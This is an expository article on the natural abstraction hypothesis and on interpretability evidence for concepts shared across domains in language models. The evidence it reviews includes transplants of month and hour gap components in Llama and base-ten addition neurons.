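Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two well-separated regions of a gas at a steady temperature. We can measure the temperature in either region, and once we know it, we can learn practically nothing more about the motions of the molecules in one region from the exact motions of those in the other. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent. The complete state of the first region meets the mediation condition but not the redundancy condition, since we can't determine it from the second region.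 The colour of a bicycle frame meets the redundancy condition, since almost any small patch of a photograph of the frame shows it. It fails the mediation condition because neighbouring patches have more in common than colour, such as the line of a tube that crosses both.

Many systems have no interesting natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a system with two parts has an exact one only if some quantity can be calculated from either part alone, and the parts are independent once that quantity is known.

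### Why another learner must have it too

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two parts of the system. Alice's model has a natural latent $\Lambda_A$, and Bob's has a latent $\Lambda_B$. If the two parts are independent given $\Lambda_B$, then $\Lambda_B$ determines $\Lambda_A$.

The proof is short if Alice's latent takes separate values, such as "hot" and "cold". Pick any value $b$ of Bob's latent and any value $v$ of Alice's, and let $p$ be the probability that $f_1(X_1) = v$ given $b$. Alice is certain that $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are equal. Bob makes the same predictions, so he is certain of it too. This means that $p$ is also the probability that $f_2(X_2) = v$, and the probability that both are equal to $v$. But given $b$ the two parts are independent, so the probability that both are equal to $v$ is $p \times p$. Hence

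$$p = p^2,$$

and $p$ is either 0 or 1. Given $b$, every value of Alice's latent is either impossible or certain, and since it must have some value, exactly one is certain. So anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out Alice's.

The proof uses the redundancy of Alice's latent but not its mediation. If Bob's latent is also natural, we can swap the names and use that mediation to show that Alice's latent determines Bob's, so the two contain the same information.

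Natural latents are also the only latents with this guarantee. Bob could use the whole of $X_1$ as his latent, because once we know $X_1$, $X_2$ adds no information about it. For Alice's latent to be recoverable whatever Bob uses, it must therefore be recoverable from $X_1$ alone and, by the same argument, from $X_2$ alone.

This freedom weakens the theorem. Bob's latent must contain the temperature, but may do so only in the sense that a complete list of molecular positions and speeds does. We can apply the theorem to a language model by letting $X_1$ be the first half of a text and $X_2$ the second. If the model predicts perfectly, the activity that carries information from the first half to the second corresponds to Bob's latent, and it must determine any natural latent of the two halves. But a model that merely kept a copy of the first half would meet this condition.

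### Assumptions and errors

The theorem assumes that both learners divide the system into the same two parts and make the same predictions about them, and that each learner's latent accounts for all the dependence between the parts. Real learners meet these conditions only roughly. The 2025 paper's main advance is a bound on the error in such cases, which earlier versions of the theory handled poorly.

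We can measure the error in bits of entropy. The outcome of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit before we look and zero afterwards. Let $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after we see one part (or the larger figure, if the parts differ), and let $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ measure how far the parts are from independent given Bob's latent. Then

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}},$$

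where the left-hand side is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains once we know Bob's.

Wentworth and Lorell consider a case where Carol tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, notes the median result (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), then repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. All biases are equally likely at the start. The two batches nearly always have the same median, and on average the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. The batches are exactly independent given the bias, so $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is zero, and the theorem implies that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's median.

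The bound depends on how we divide the data. A single roll of a loaded die gives little information about how the die is loaded, but 500 rolls give a lot. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend treating 1,000 rolls as two parts of 500. The loading is close to a natural latent under that division, but not if each roll is its own part.

### Shared latents and shared computations

A two-coin example, made up for illustration, shows what this theory covers and what it leaves out. Someone tosses a red coin and a blue coin 25 times each. Each coin's probability of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7, and we don't know which. The red tosses are one domain and the blue tosses are another.

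Suppose first that a single random choice sets the bias of both coins. If we guess 0.7 when a set has 13 or more heads, and 0.3 otherwise, we are right about 98% of the time from either set alone. On average, seeing one set reduces our uncertainty about the bias from 1 bit to about 0.07 bits. The two sets are also independent given the bias, so the bias is an approximate natural latent. If another learner has a latent that explains the connection between the coins, knowing that latent must leave at most about 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the bias.

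Now suppose that a separate random choice sets the bias of each coin. The red tosses then give no information about the blue ones. By the same $p = p^2$ argument as before, any quantity that we could read from either set alone must be a constant, so the only shared latent is a trivial one. Yet a network that has to guess both biases may well use one counting procedure for both coins. It could count heads with the same units, whatever the colour of the coin, and check whether the total is above 12.

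A network could also have two separate counters, and the theorem doesn't imply either design. When the coins have the same bias, a network could process the red and blue tosses with separate circuits and still form a single representation of the bias. So the theorem applies to shared latents but not to shared computations.

The conference prompts that Arora and colleagues used contain both kinds of sharing. A completed prompt has two intervals, such as January to March and May to July. If we choose the starting months independently, the gap of two months is an exact natural latent of these intervals. We can work out the gap from either interval, and once we know it, knowing one starting month doesn't help us predict the other. The same is true of the two intervals in a clock prompt, so the theory gives a reason to expect a network to represent a gap in each domain. But the gap in a sentence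 about a conference doesn't help us predict the gap in another sentence about train times, so the theory gives no reason for a network to represent the two in the same way. That would change if people often wrote that January to March is as many steps as one o'clock to three o'clock, because the gap would then be a latent of the two domains together.

The natural abstraction hypothesis best fits the weakest kind of sharing between domains, in which a network handles the same thing in two surface forms. An English and a French report of one football match both give the score, and most of what connects the reports is the match. The hypothesis fits analogies worst. The solar system and the hydrogen atom obey laws of the same form, but measuring a planet's distance from the sun gives no information about where an electron is.

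The theory can still cover shared rules if the rule is treated as an unknown quantity, since a learner that has seen no data doesn't know which rule each domain follows. If the learner starts out believing that both domains follow the same rule, and each domain's data is enough to reveal it, the rule is a natural latent of the two bodies of data. But that initial belief already connects the domains. A learner without it could discover the rule separately in each domain and never treat the two as the same rule.

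### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation comes closer to covering shared computations. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and clerks answer them from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to write the notebooks so that the clerks fetch as little text as possible.

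Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If we explained these equations in each subject's notebook, a visitor who asked about both subjects would get the explanation twice. It is better to put differential equations in their own notebook, tagged with both subjects. This resembles a concept family, since one set of mathematical tools serves two domains that otherwise have little in common.

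Eisenstat proved that if two people organise the same material nearly as well as possible in this sense, their notebooks will approximately correspond. *Elementary condensation* (2026) explains this as meaning that there is a right answer about which concepts are in a body of data. Natural latents are a special case, in which one notebook holds everything that the questions have in common. Condensation also allows concepts that belong to only some of the questions, or to just one.

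The theory has two versions, and only the algorithmic one can include the notebook on differential equations. In the probabilistic version, the subject of Eisenstat's paper, the notebooks are latent variables. As Demski notes, information has to be variable to appear in a latent. A coin's bias can appear if we don't know it, but fixed background knowledge can't. Differential equations and the rule for counting heads never vary, so they are excluded. In the algorithmic version, the notebooks are pieces of text or code, and the aim is to keep them short. A fixed rule adds length each time it is written, which is a reason to write it only once.

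That reason depends on visitors asking several questions at once. If each visitor asked only one, writing a separate answer to each question would be most efficient, and sharing would have no benefit. Demski suggests penalizing storage, which would again discourage duplicates, but this brings back the compression argument and its weaknesses. He also points out that the theory ignores the work of computing an answer from the notebooks. Fetching a notebook has no clear counterpart in an ordinary neural network, which runs an input through all its layers whatever the question.

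Perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a case where it works. Every observation is the sum of the rolls of two dice from a larger set of loaded dice. Each die contributes to many observations, so we can still work out how it is loaded if we lose some of those observations. Two good descriptions of this data should then agree about the dice, one for one. Eisenstat calls such examples artificial and would like better ones.

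In less tidy cases, the agreement is looser. One of Eisenstat's examples is a random walk, a quantity that randomly goes up or down by one at each step. We can describe a long walk by recording its position at a few points and filling in the stretches between them. Two people who choose different points will not have matching latents, but each latent of one should approximately follow from a small group of the other's. If this is typical, two learners should agree on groups of concepts more often than on single concepts.

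### Chan, Lang and Jenner's critique

Chan and colleagues separate two ideas that people often conflate under the name of natural abstraction. The first is that many learners converge on similar concepts. The second is that these concepts are functions of information that appears redundantly in many parts of a system. Chan and colleagues argue that the theorems, which all concern the second idea, give little support to the first.

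Part of this critique is about infinite limits. The telephone theorem, one of Wentworth's early results, shows that information passed along an infinite chain of variables is, in the limit, either perfectly conserved or completely lost. But the concepts we care about belong in the middle of the chain. The speed of a gear, for example, matters to someone standing a few feet away but is irrelevant in another galaxy. The 2025 theorem largely answers this objection, because it applies to two finite parts and has an explicit error bound.

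Their objection about encoding still stands. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If no two inputs share an output, the output of such a function still contains all the information about the input, in the information-theoretic sense. If Bob's latent were Alice's latent put through such a function, it would satisfy the theorem perfectly. Wentworth agreed in 2023 that the theory needed an account of encoding, but the 2025 result still shows only that one latent is a function of the other. A transplant like that of Arora and colleagues needs much more, because the gap component from a clock prompt has to be in a form that the machinery for calendar prompts can use.

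A related problem is that redundancy doesn't single out individual concepts. The speed $\omega$ and the temperature $T$ of a gear are both redundant, since we can estimate them from any small patch of it, but so is any mixture $a\omega + bT$. If natural abstractions are to resemble human concepts, something must distinguish speed and temperature from their mixtures, and when Chan and colleagues wrote, no theorem did. The uniqueness result for natural latents doesn't help, because a learner that stores $\omega + T$ and $\omega - T$ has the same information as one that stores $\omega$ and $T$. Condensation puts speed and temperature into separate notebooks if some observations depend only on the speed and others only on the temperature, but it keeps them together if every observation depends on both.

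The choice of parts is a harder problem, because it can determine whether information is redundant. Chan and colleagues describe two particles on a line that are either both to the left of zero or both to the right. Either particle's position reveals the side, so there is one bit of redundant information. But physicists often describe a pair of particles by its centre of mass and the distance between the two. In this description, the centre of mass reveals the side and the distance gives no information about it, so the redundancy disappears even though the particles are the same.

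Wentworth replies that space supplies a preferred division into parts. Physical influences travel from one place to the next, so it makes sense to treat separate regions as separate parts and to avoid variables that mix the states of distant regions. Jenner was not fully convinced, because the centre of mass of many particles is an ordinary variable that mixes their states. The 2025 paper doesn't settle the matter, since it assumes that the learners agree on the parts. Wentworth's reply helps even less with concepts that span domains, because months and hours do not occupy different regions of space, and a researcher decides which sentences count as being about one or the other.

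Perhaps the biggest gap is that no theorem shows that training will produce a learner with natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer two reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest latent that makes the parts independent, so using it helps a system that must predict one part from another through a narrow channel. It is also the largest quantity that every part reveals, so tracking it helps a system that must cope with missing or unreliable inputs. Both reasons are plausible, but they are intuitions about optimised systems in general. The first also depends on limited capacity pushing a system towards the smallest latent, and the small networks in the previous section show that this pressure can be unreliable.

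Chan and colleagues also complained in 2023 that there had been very few experiments on the hypothesis, which Wentworth calls mainly empirical. Wentworth and Lorell cite comparisons between separately trained networks as evidence of agreement, but their own paper contains no experiments on trained networks. Wentworth once wrote that the low dimension of information at a distance was "now basically proven", but has since agreed that this was too strong.

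### What are abstractions contingent on?

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, proposed in 2026, keeps a weaker form of Wentworth's third claim. It is named after convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar bodies, although their ancestors looked quite different, because they all had to swim fast. Fast swimmers tend to evolve this shape if they already have a backbone. Squid also hunt in the sea, but they look very different because they have no backbone. On this view, learners likewise converge on a concept when they face similar data and similar pressures, and the interesting question is which of these conditions the concept depends on.

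Some concepts may depend on very little about the learner. For example, any learner in a world of lasting objects has a use for counting. Other concepts may depend on the learner's size or senses, so an animal that navigates by smell will divide up a forest differently from one that navigates by sight. A network trained on human writing shares more with us than a world of lasting objects, so we should expect it to have concepts such as money and promises too.

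Image classifiers show how agreement can depend on a condition that nobody had noticed. Ordinary classifiers and people agree about which photographs show apples. But a change to the pixels too small for a person to see can make a classifier confident that the apple is a toaster, so its concept of an apple differs from ours in ways that ordinary photographs don't reveal. Stanislav Fort and colleagues built classifiers that examine each image at several resolutions at once. To make one of these see a dinosaur in a picture of an elephant, an attack had to colour the elephant green and add spikes, which makes sense to a person too. The human-like concept seems to depend partly on handling several scales. (Other researchers later found attacks that defeat these classifiers, so the match with human vision is only partial.)

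Both hypotheses predict that similar networks trained on similar data will agree, so such agreement doesn't favor either one. Their predictions differ when the learner changes but the world it learns about stays the same. A concept that survives large changes in architecture, training objective and sensory input is a better candidate for a natural abstraction.

By this standard, the sharing between domains in Lampinen's and Minegishi's small networks looks contingent, because it varied with the random starting weights or with settings such as weight decay while the domains stayed the same. The theory of natural latents makes no prediction about shared computations, so these results don't count against it. They are a reason not to assume that a network will find the structure two domains have in common just because that structure exists.

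### Human instruments and theories

Temperature is the standard example of a natural abstraction, but neural networks learn about it from thermometer readings and physics textbooks, not from observing molecules. People choose what to measure and photograph, build the instruments, and label the results with terms from existing theories. Critics therefore object that when many networks converge on a concept, they may be converging on human science, because it shaped the data they were all trained on.

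The objection also applies to the physics. To derive the laws of heat from the motion of molecules, physicists have to decide which microscopic arrangements count as the same state and assume that the universe began in a very special condition. If other choices are possible, another civilisation might find different "natural" quantities in the same gas.

The best reply is that instruments are not arbitrary. A mercury column, a sealed flask of gas and an infrared sensor work in different ways, yet their readings of a room's temperature match, and a reading at one end of the room predicts a reading at the other. Nobody could build a range of instruments whose readings matched in this way for the position of one particular molecule. Temperature readings can match because temperature is redundant in Wentworth and Lorell's sense. On this account, people built thermometers because temperature is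 a natural latent, and the networks inherited a concept that was already natural.

Some evidence also comes from animals, which have no instruments or theories. Chan and colleagues quote a survey reporting that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at a particular angle, although the arrangement of these neurons in the brain differs between species.

This reply supports the claim that the world abstracts well and explains why people would use the resulting summaries, but part of the objection remains. If networks learn the concept of temperature from us, their agreement about it is not independent evidence that a wide variety of learners would find it. Stronger evidence would have to come from networks that learn from raw simulations or sensor data without human labels.

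The reply hardly applies to months and hours. The cycle of the seasons is a fact about the Earth, but dividing it into twelve months is a convention (there are about 12.4 new moons in a year), and so is dividing the clock face into twelve hours. A network that represents both as cycles of twelve has learned something true about human timekeeping, and we should expect other networks trained on human writing to learn it too.

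## What shared structure has been found inside language models?

Llama-3.1-8B handles months and hours with partly the same machinery, though the theory of natural latents gives no reason to expect this. Researchers have also found sharing between languages, between text and pictures, and between subjects that have little in common except that both involve adding numbers. Sharing is least surprising when a model processes one concept in several forms.

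### One concept in several languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Researchers at Anthropic built a replacement model that imitates part of each of Claude's layers, using a total of 30 million features that people can often interpret. In all three languages, features for small size and for antonyms led to features for large size. Separate features tracked the language and selected the right word.

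The researchers then swapped these parts one at a time in Claude itself. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym of "small", in French for the French prompt and in Chinese for the Chinese one. When they replaced the features for size with features for heat, also from an English prompt, Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. If Claude had a separate antonym circuit for each language, parts taken from an English prompt should not have worked in the Chinese prompt.

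The sharing is incomplete, though. Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 affected the answer enough to appear in all three circuit diagrams. The synonym features determined the answer only at about four times their normal strength. English also works as a kind of default, because the multilingual features for "large" connect more strongly to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

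The antonym example is also a selected success, since the researchers say their method satisfactorily explains only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The method treats attention as fixed, but the antonym features seem to act largely by changing what the model attends to, so the diagrams leave out an important step. A simpler measurement is less open to selection. The researchers had paragraphs on many subjects translated, then measured the number of features active in both versions as a share of those active in either. In the middle layers, translations shared many more features than unrelated paragraphs did. The first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, as we would expect, since they handle the particular words going in and coming out.

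### Words and pictures

In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) asked whether a direction found using text can also change the images a model generates. They used three models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which generate both text and images one token at a time with the same weights.

To find a direction for happiness, they wrote 100 pairs of short sentences that differed only in the last word, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". The steering vector was the average difference in activity between the happy and the sad sentences, like the arrow from false to true statements. They made a second vector the same way from pairs of edited images. Then they added each vector to the model's activity while it generated text and while it generated images, and had another AI model judge whether the output had become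 happier.

In UniAR's middle layers, vectors from text had on average 84% of the effect on images that image vectors had. Vectors from images had 74% of the effect on text that text vectors had. Even concepts that belong mainly to one medium carried over recognisably. A vector for formal language made people in images wear formal clothes, and one for low image resolution led to shorter text that expressed uncertainty.

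In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors steered images better than image vectors did, with average scores of 110% and 120%, but mostly because the image vectors were weak. Size transferred well from text to images (112% on average across the models) and poorly from images to text (32%). The vectors for left and right failed to transfer almost everywhere, but they barely worked in their own medium either, so this failure is not good evidence that the models represent left and right separately in text and images.

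UniAR's image tokens come from a vision system that had already been trained to align with language, whereas those of Emu3.5 and Liquid come from systems trained to reconstruct pixels. Zeng and colleagues suspect that this is why UniAR's transfer was the strongest. Some of the sharing in UniAR may therefore have been present before the model learned to generate anything.

Earlier studies of such models had mostly found separation between text and images. Their representations lay nearly at right angles, circuits for the same task were often disjoint, and when researchers edited facts on the text side, the changes mostly failed to show up in pictures. Steering vectors can still carry over, because the step from sad to happy may have the same direction in both sets of representations even if the sets are far apart. Similarly, the two sets of entities in Minegishi and colleagues' toy transformer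 had matching arrangements in different places. Zeng and colleagues found that the text and image vectors of many concepts point in similar directions, and that the most closely aligned pairs carried over best.

### Doing a task and representing it

The evidence so far suggests that a language model has one representation of "antonym" and uses it whenever a task calls for an antonym. However, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that the representation that changes least between formats can be different from the one that causes the model's output.

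The researchers gave four Llama and Qwen models prompts containing a few examples of a relation, such as hot–cold and big–small, followed by a word whose counterpart the model had to supply. The prompts covered seven relations, including antonyms, categories and past tenses. Each relation appeared in three formats: English questions, the same questions in another language, and English multiple choice.

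The experiment compares two ways of choosing attention heads, the units that make up a transformer's attention. The first selects heads that cause the right answer. The researchers spoiled a prompt by mismatching its examples (house–cold, eagle–small), replaced one head's activity with its activity from an intact prompt, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. The summed outputs of the most effective heads are called a function vector. The second selects heads whose outputs are similar whenever the relation is the same, whatever the format. The sum of these heads' outputs is called a concept vector.

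The two methods picked almost entirely different attention heads, with between zero and four shared among each method's top 20, depending on the model. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, while concept vectors were much more alike across formats.

To see what each vector does, Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B a prompt with three antonym pairs, two English–French translations and then the word "salty". Unsteered, the model favoured the French for "salty" and gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of 2%. They then added antonym vectors taken from prompts in each format. The table shows which continuations gained the most probability, in percentage points:

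| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English question | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French question | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), the beginnings of French words for "sweet" | "sweet" (+54) |
| English multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts seems to represent something like "answer with a bracketed letter", and the one from French prompts "give the antonym in French". The concept vector represents "antonym" in every row. But this example makes concept vectors look more effective than they were overall, since they usually had smaller effects than function vectors from a matching format. When the prompt contained no examples of the relation, adding a concept vector did almost nothing, while adding a function vector could still start the task.

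This contradicts Anthropic's result less than it seems to. Anthropic's researchers swapped features they had separated from the features for language, while a function vector sums the full output of a set of heads, including language and format. A right angle between two such sums doesn't rule out a small shared part masked by large differences in format. Opiełka and colleagues also found that the same function-vector heads mattered when they copied activity from one format into another. So the same heads may be involved in every format but produce different outputs.

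One proposed explanation is that concept vectors detect which relation is present while function vectors apply it. Another is that concept vectors belong to a backup circuit that ordinary prompts don't need. Under either explanation, finding that a representation stays the same across formats does not by itself show that the model relies on it.

Some relations may have no such stable representation. *Causality ≠ Invariance* follows an earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), which found stable concept vectors for antonyms and categories but not for "previous" and "next". That makes a stable representation less likely for months and hours, because both cycles are built from the relation "next".

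### Two months and two hours

Arora and colleagues nevertheless found a representation of gaps in a cycle that works for both. In their conference prompts, the model has to add the gap between months $A$ and $B$ to month $C$, which gives the answer $D = C + (B - A)$, modulo 12. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on all 1,728 combinations of three months, in ten versions with different names, events and dates. When the three months were all different, the model's first guess was right 62.2% of the time, and the right month was among its top three guesses 85.4% of the time. (Picking three months at random would succeed 25% of the time.)

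They recorded the activity at the last position of the prompt, where the model has to produce the missing month, after each of its 32 layers. To separate the effects of individual months from those of their combinations, they split it into eight parts:

$$\phi(A,B,C) = \mu + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_{AB} + h_{BC} + h_{CA} + h_{ABC}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all combinations, and $h_A$ is how much the average changes when we fix the first month. To get $h_{AB}$, we fix the first two months, average over the third, and subtract $\mu$, $h_A$ and $h_B$. This leaves the effect of the pair that neither month has alone. The last part, $h_{ABC}$, is the original activity minus the other seven parts, so all eight always add up to the original activity. Statisticians call this an analysis of variance.

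A made-up unit shows why the gap must appear in $h_{AB}$. Suppose its activity is 1 when $B$ is two months after $A$ and 0 otherwise. For any given $A$, exactly one of the twelve months $B$ switches it on, so its average is always 1/12 and $h_A$ is zero. For the same reason, $h_B$ is zero. All the variation is in $h_{AB}$, which is 11/12 when the gap is two months and −1/12 when it isn't. Similarly, a unit that is active only when the answer is July would appear entirely in $h_{ABC}$, because no two of the months determine the answer.

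Real activity is less tidy, so Arora and colleagues measured how closely $h_{AB}$ follows the gap $\gamma = B - A$. If $\bar h_\gamma$ is the average of $h_{AB}$ over all pairs with gap $\gamma$, the measure is

$$m = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar h_\gamma \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_{AB} \rVert^2}.$$

This value is 1 if $h_{AB}$ depends only on the gap, and averages about 0.09 for a random pattern. The pair component follows the gap closely from the early layers on. The three-way component has no clear order until about layer 18, where it suddenly begins to follow the answer and becomes much larger.

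Ablation shows the same change. Removing $h_{AB}$ lowers accuracy most around layers 15 to 17, and removing $h_{ABC}$ lowers it most from about layer 18. A reverse test deleted everything except the average and one component. Keeping only $h_{AB}$ preserved accuracy until about layer 17. Keeping only $h_{ABC}$ in later layers gave better answers than the intact model, so some of what was deleted may have been interfering with the answers.

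The later component also depends on the early one. When the researchers removed $h_{AB}$ at layer 15, $h_{ABC}$ did not make its usual jump at layer 18. When they replaced the average component for one gap with the average for a gap four months longer, the model's answer shifted towards the month four months later. Six other models showed the same sequence, although in the Gemma models the change was spread over several layers.

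For the transplant, Arora and colleagues replaced the pair component of a calendar prompt with that of the matching clock prompt, for example the component for January and March with the one for one o'clock and three o'clock. This restored much of the accuracy lost by removing the calendar's own component. It could have worked merely because the machinery for months needed some activity of roughly the right kind. To test this, they also transplanted a clock component for a different gap. The calendar answer moved by the corresponding number of months, so the later layers must be able to extract the size of the gap from clock activity.

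Putting clock components into calendar prompts improved Llama's answers over the unmodified model's, while putting calendar components into clock prompts made its answers worse. One possible reason is that the clock components are cleaner, since the model is also better at clock prompts.

Both prompts concern scheduling and have nearly the same wording, so the model might share a representation of "length of an appointment" rather than one of steps along a cycle. The best evidence against this comes from weekdays and the seven notes of the musical scale, which are also cycles of equal length. The music prompt compares intervals between notes, not appointments, yet pair components generally still carried over, though how well depended on the model and the direction. But even here, both prompts state that one interval is the same as another, and none of the transplants connects two subjects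 that people would describe in quite different sentences.

Transplants of the three-way component worked for the domains of months and hours in the two Llama models, but mostly failed elsewhere. The transplants worked much better after the researchers rotated one domain's component to line up with the other's. They fitted the rotation on some versions of the prompts and tested it on the rest. The failures seem to occur partly because the models store answers from different domains in different directions. But because the researchers supplied the rotation, its success shows only that the two domains have similarly shaped representations, not that a single mechanism in the model can use both.

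### Order that the model doesn't use

In the earlier example, which runs from January to March and then starts again in May, the model could also compute two other gaps, from March to May and from May back to January. Neither helps with the answer, but the components $h_{BC}$ and $h_{CA}$ follow their respective gaps about as closely as $h_{AB}$ follows the useful gap from January to March.

Removing either of them hardly changed accuracy at any layer. Keeping only one of them and the average made accuracy fall sharply from about layer 15. If Arora and colleagues had only plotted the components, they might have reported three representations of a gap, two of which were irrelevant to the task.

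They then looked for the source of this order with prompts that removed the calculation. One gave the dates of a conference and asked which month comes after a third, unrelated month. Another listed three talks and asked for the date of the second. The pair components were now weak but still followed the gaps between months. It seems that months only have to appear together to produce this pattern, which fits other work that derives the circular arrangement of months from the statistics of text. The three-way component stayed close to zero, so it depends on the task.

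### Counting in tens

Months, weekdays and hours all form loops in Llama's activity, but the model doesn't seem to answer a question like "what month is six months after August?" by moving six steps around the loop. Feucht and colleagues found the loop at the word "August". But at the end of the question, where the model combines the month with the number, no loop for the answer appeared until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already added the two quantities at layer 18.

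They showed this by transplanting activity between questions and plain sums. First they trained a procedure to find a small part of the model's activity, 8 dimensions for months, that determined the output. When they moved this part from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month that 14 stands for if counting continues past December. The predicted month appeared about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without a transplant. For weekdays and hours, the predicted answer also appeared at least 40% of the time.

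In the opposite transplant, moving the activity from "six months after August" into a sum made the model produce 14 or, oddly, 114. This happened in more than 60% of cases, and the model never produced a month. Questions with the same answer gave different numbers if their sums differed, so two questions whose answer was March could give 3 and 15. The model can't reliably name the month twenty months after October, but transplants from such questions when it got them wrong still produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month.

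We can picture the number inside the model as a row of dials. A dial with period $T$ shows the number $n$ as the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right),$$

so it returns to the same position after every $T$ steps. In plain sums, Feucht and colleagues could reliably read dials with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The first tells even numbers from odd ones, and the third gives the last digit. All six periods divide 100, so these dials look the same for 14 and 114, which makes the odd extra answer less surprising. On a dial with period 12, 14 and 2 would coincide, and the model could read off February directly. It doesn't use one.

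The researchers then changed the dials while the model answered questions about the calendar. When asked which month is four months after March, the model computes 7, so setting the dials to 6 should make it answer June instead of July. These changes moved the answers as expected for months, weekdays and hours, even though the researchers had located the dials using sums alone. They had to amplify the dials tenfold, which suggests that something else in the model's activity also carries the answer.

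The 28 neurons mentioned at the start of the report operate these dials. Each has a single period, so a neuron with period 10 that responds to 06:00, for example, also responds to 16:00. Removing all 28 cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons of that type in the layer instead left it at 86%. Not every task uses all 28 to the same degree. By the researchers' threshold, 16 neurons matter for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these are among the 28 for addition.

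This is the most detailed account yet of one mechanism that a model uses in several domains, but it covers a single model and only questions that require counting forwards. Feucht and colleagues also did not work out how the model turns 14 into February, the one step that has to differ between domains.

### Addition in citations and tables

The calendar questions contain a number and the word "after", which hint at addition. Anthropic's researchers also found addition where nothing in the text indicates that it is needed. While tracing how Claude adds 36 and 59, they found a feature that represents adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They then searched a large collection of texts for other places where this feature was active.

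The feature was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, and volume 36 came out in 1995. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes, at a point where an observation had begun at 6 minutes past the hour and the next number was the minute it ended, 45. A third example was a column of costs in which each entry was about $9,000 higher than the last.

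An active feature may have no effect, as the unused gaps in the conference prompts show, so the researchers tested the one in the citation by replacing it with a feature for two numbers ending in 9. The year changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. This shows that Claude used the feature to work out the year, at least in this case. The researchers report no such test for the two tables. They also don't know how Claude recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it finds the two numbers to add.

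Claude can also use the result of an addition as an intermediate step. When it completes the expression (4 + 5) * 3, its features for 4 + 5 push it towards saying "9", but they also activate features that use 9 as a step towards 27. Other features detect that the expression has a further step and favour the second route. A shared adder is useful only if the rest of the network can control how its output is used, and this example suggests one way of doing so.

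### What base ten says about sharing

These are the clearest cases of unlike subjects sharing neurons, but the sharing can't be explained by matching structure, since there are seven weekdays and twelve months and both use the same adder. Llama treats all these domains as numbered lists. We therefore can't infer that the model represents an analogy between two domains just because they use the same neurons.

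The periods come from the human convention of writing numbers in base ten, not from anything about months or hours. A model that predicts written numbers has to predict their digits correctly. If people wrote numbers in base twelve, the sum of 6 and 8 would be "12", meaning one twelve and two, and its last digit would already give the month eight months after June, February. A model trained on such text might well develop a dial with period 12, which would make its general adder hard to distinguish from a special mechanism for months. This is a guess that researchers could test by training small models on numbers in different bases.

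This result gives mixed support to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Counting and addition are good candidates for concepts that many learners would acquire, since they apply to any world with separate objects, but the form addition takes in Llama is a poor candidate because it depends on how people write numbers. Other language models trained on decimal numbers may well have the same dials, but that would reflect our notation as much as the nature of numbers.

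Claude uses human notation to add numbers, but not the human method. It uses rough rules to estimate the size of the sum and also works out the exact last digit. When the researchers asked how it had added 36 and 59, it gave the textbook explanation of carrying the one, which came from human writing and did not describe the procedure it had developed during training.

Llama may use both a cycle and the adder on the conference prompts. On a cycle, November to January is the same gap as January to March, whereas plain subtraction gives −10 for the first and 2 for the second. The component that Arora and colleagues transplanted treats the two gaps as largely the same, and steering works with an average over pairs that cross the year's end and pairs that don't, so the model seems to represent the gap as a distance around the cycle. But the answer forms at layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues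 found the base-ten adder. Llama could be feeding a cyclic gap into an ordinary adder, though neither study tests this.

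## Do models trained on physics simulations reuse concepts between systems?

Llama and Claude learned about months, clocks and journal volumes from text that people wrote. Some writers may already have compared these subjects, and even those who didn't used words like "after" and "between" for all of them. A physics simulation file contains no such hints, only a grid of numbers that gives, for example, the pressure at every point of a fluid at every moment. If a network trained on such files represents two physical systems alike, it didn't learn the similarity from language.

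People still shape the data, since they write the equations and choose which systems to simulate and which quantities to record. But they don't label the results, so simulations come closer to providing the evidence needed to test the natural abstraction hypothesis.

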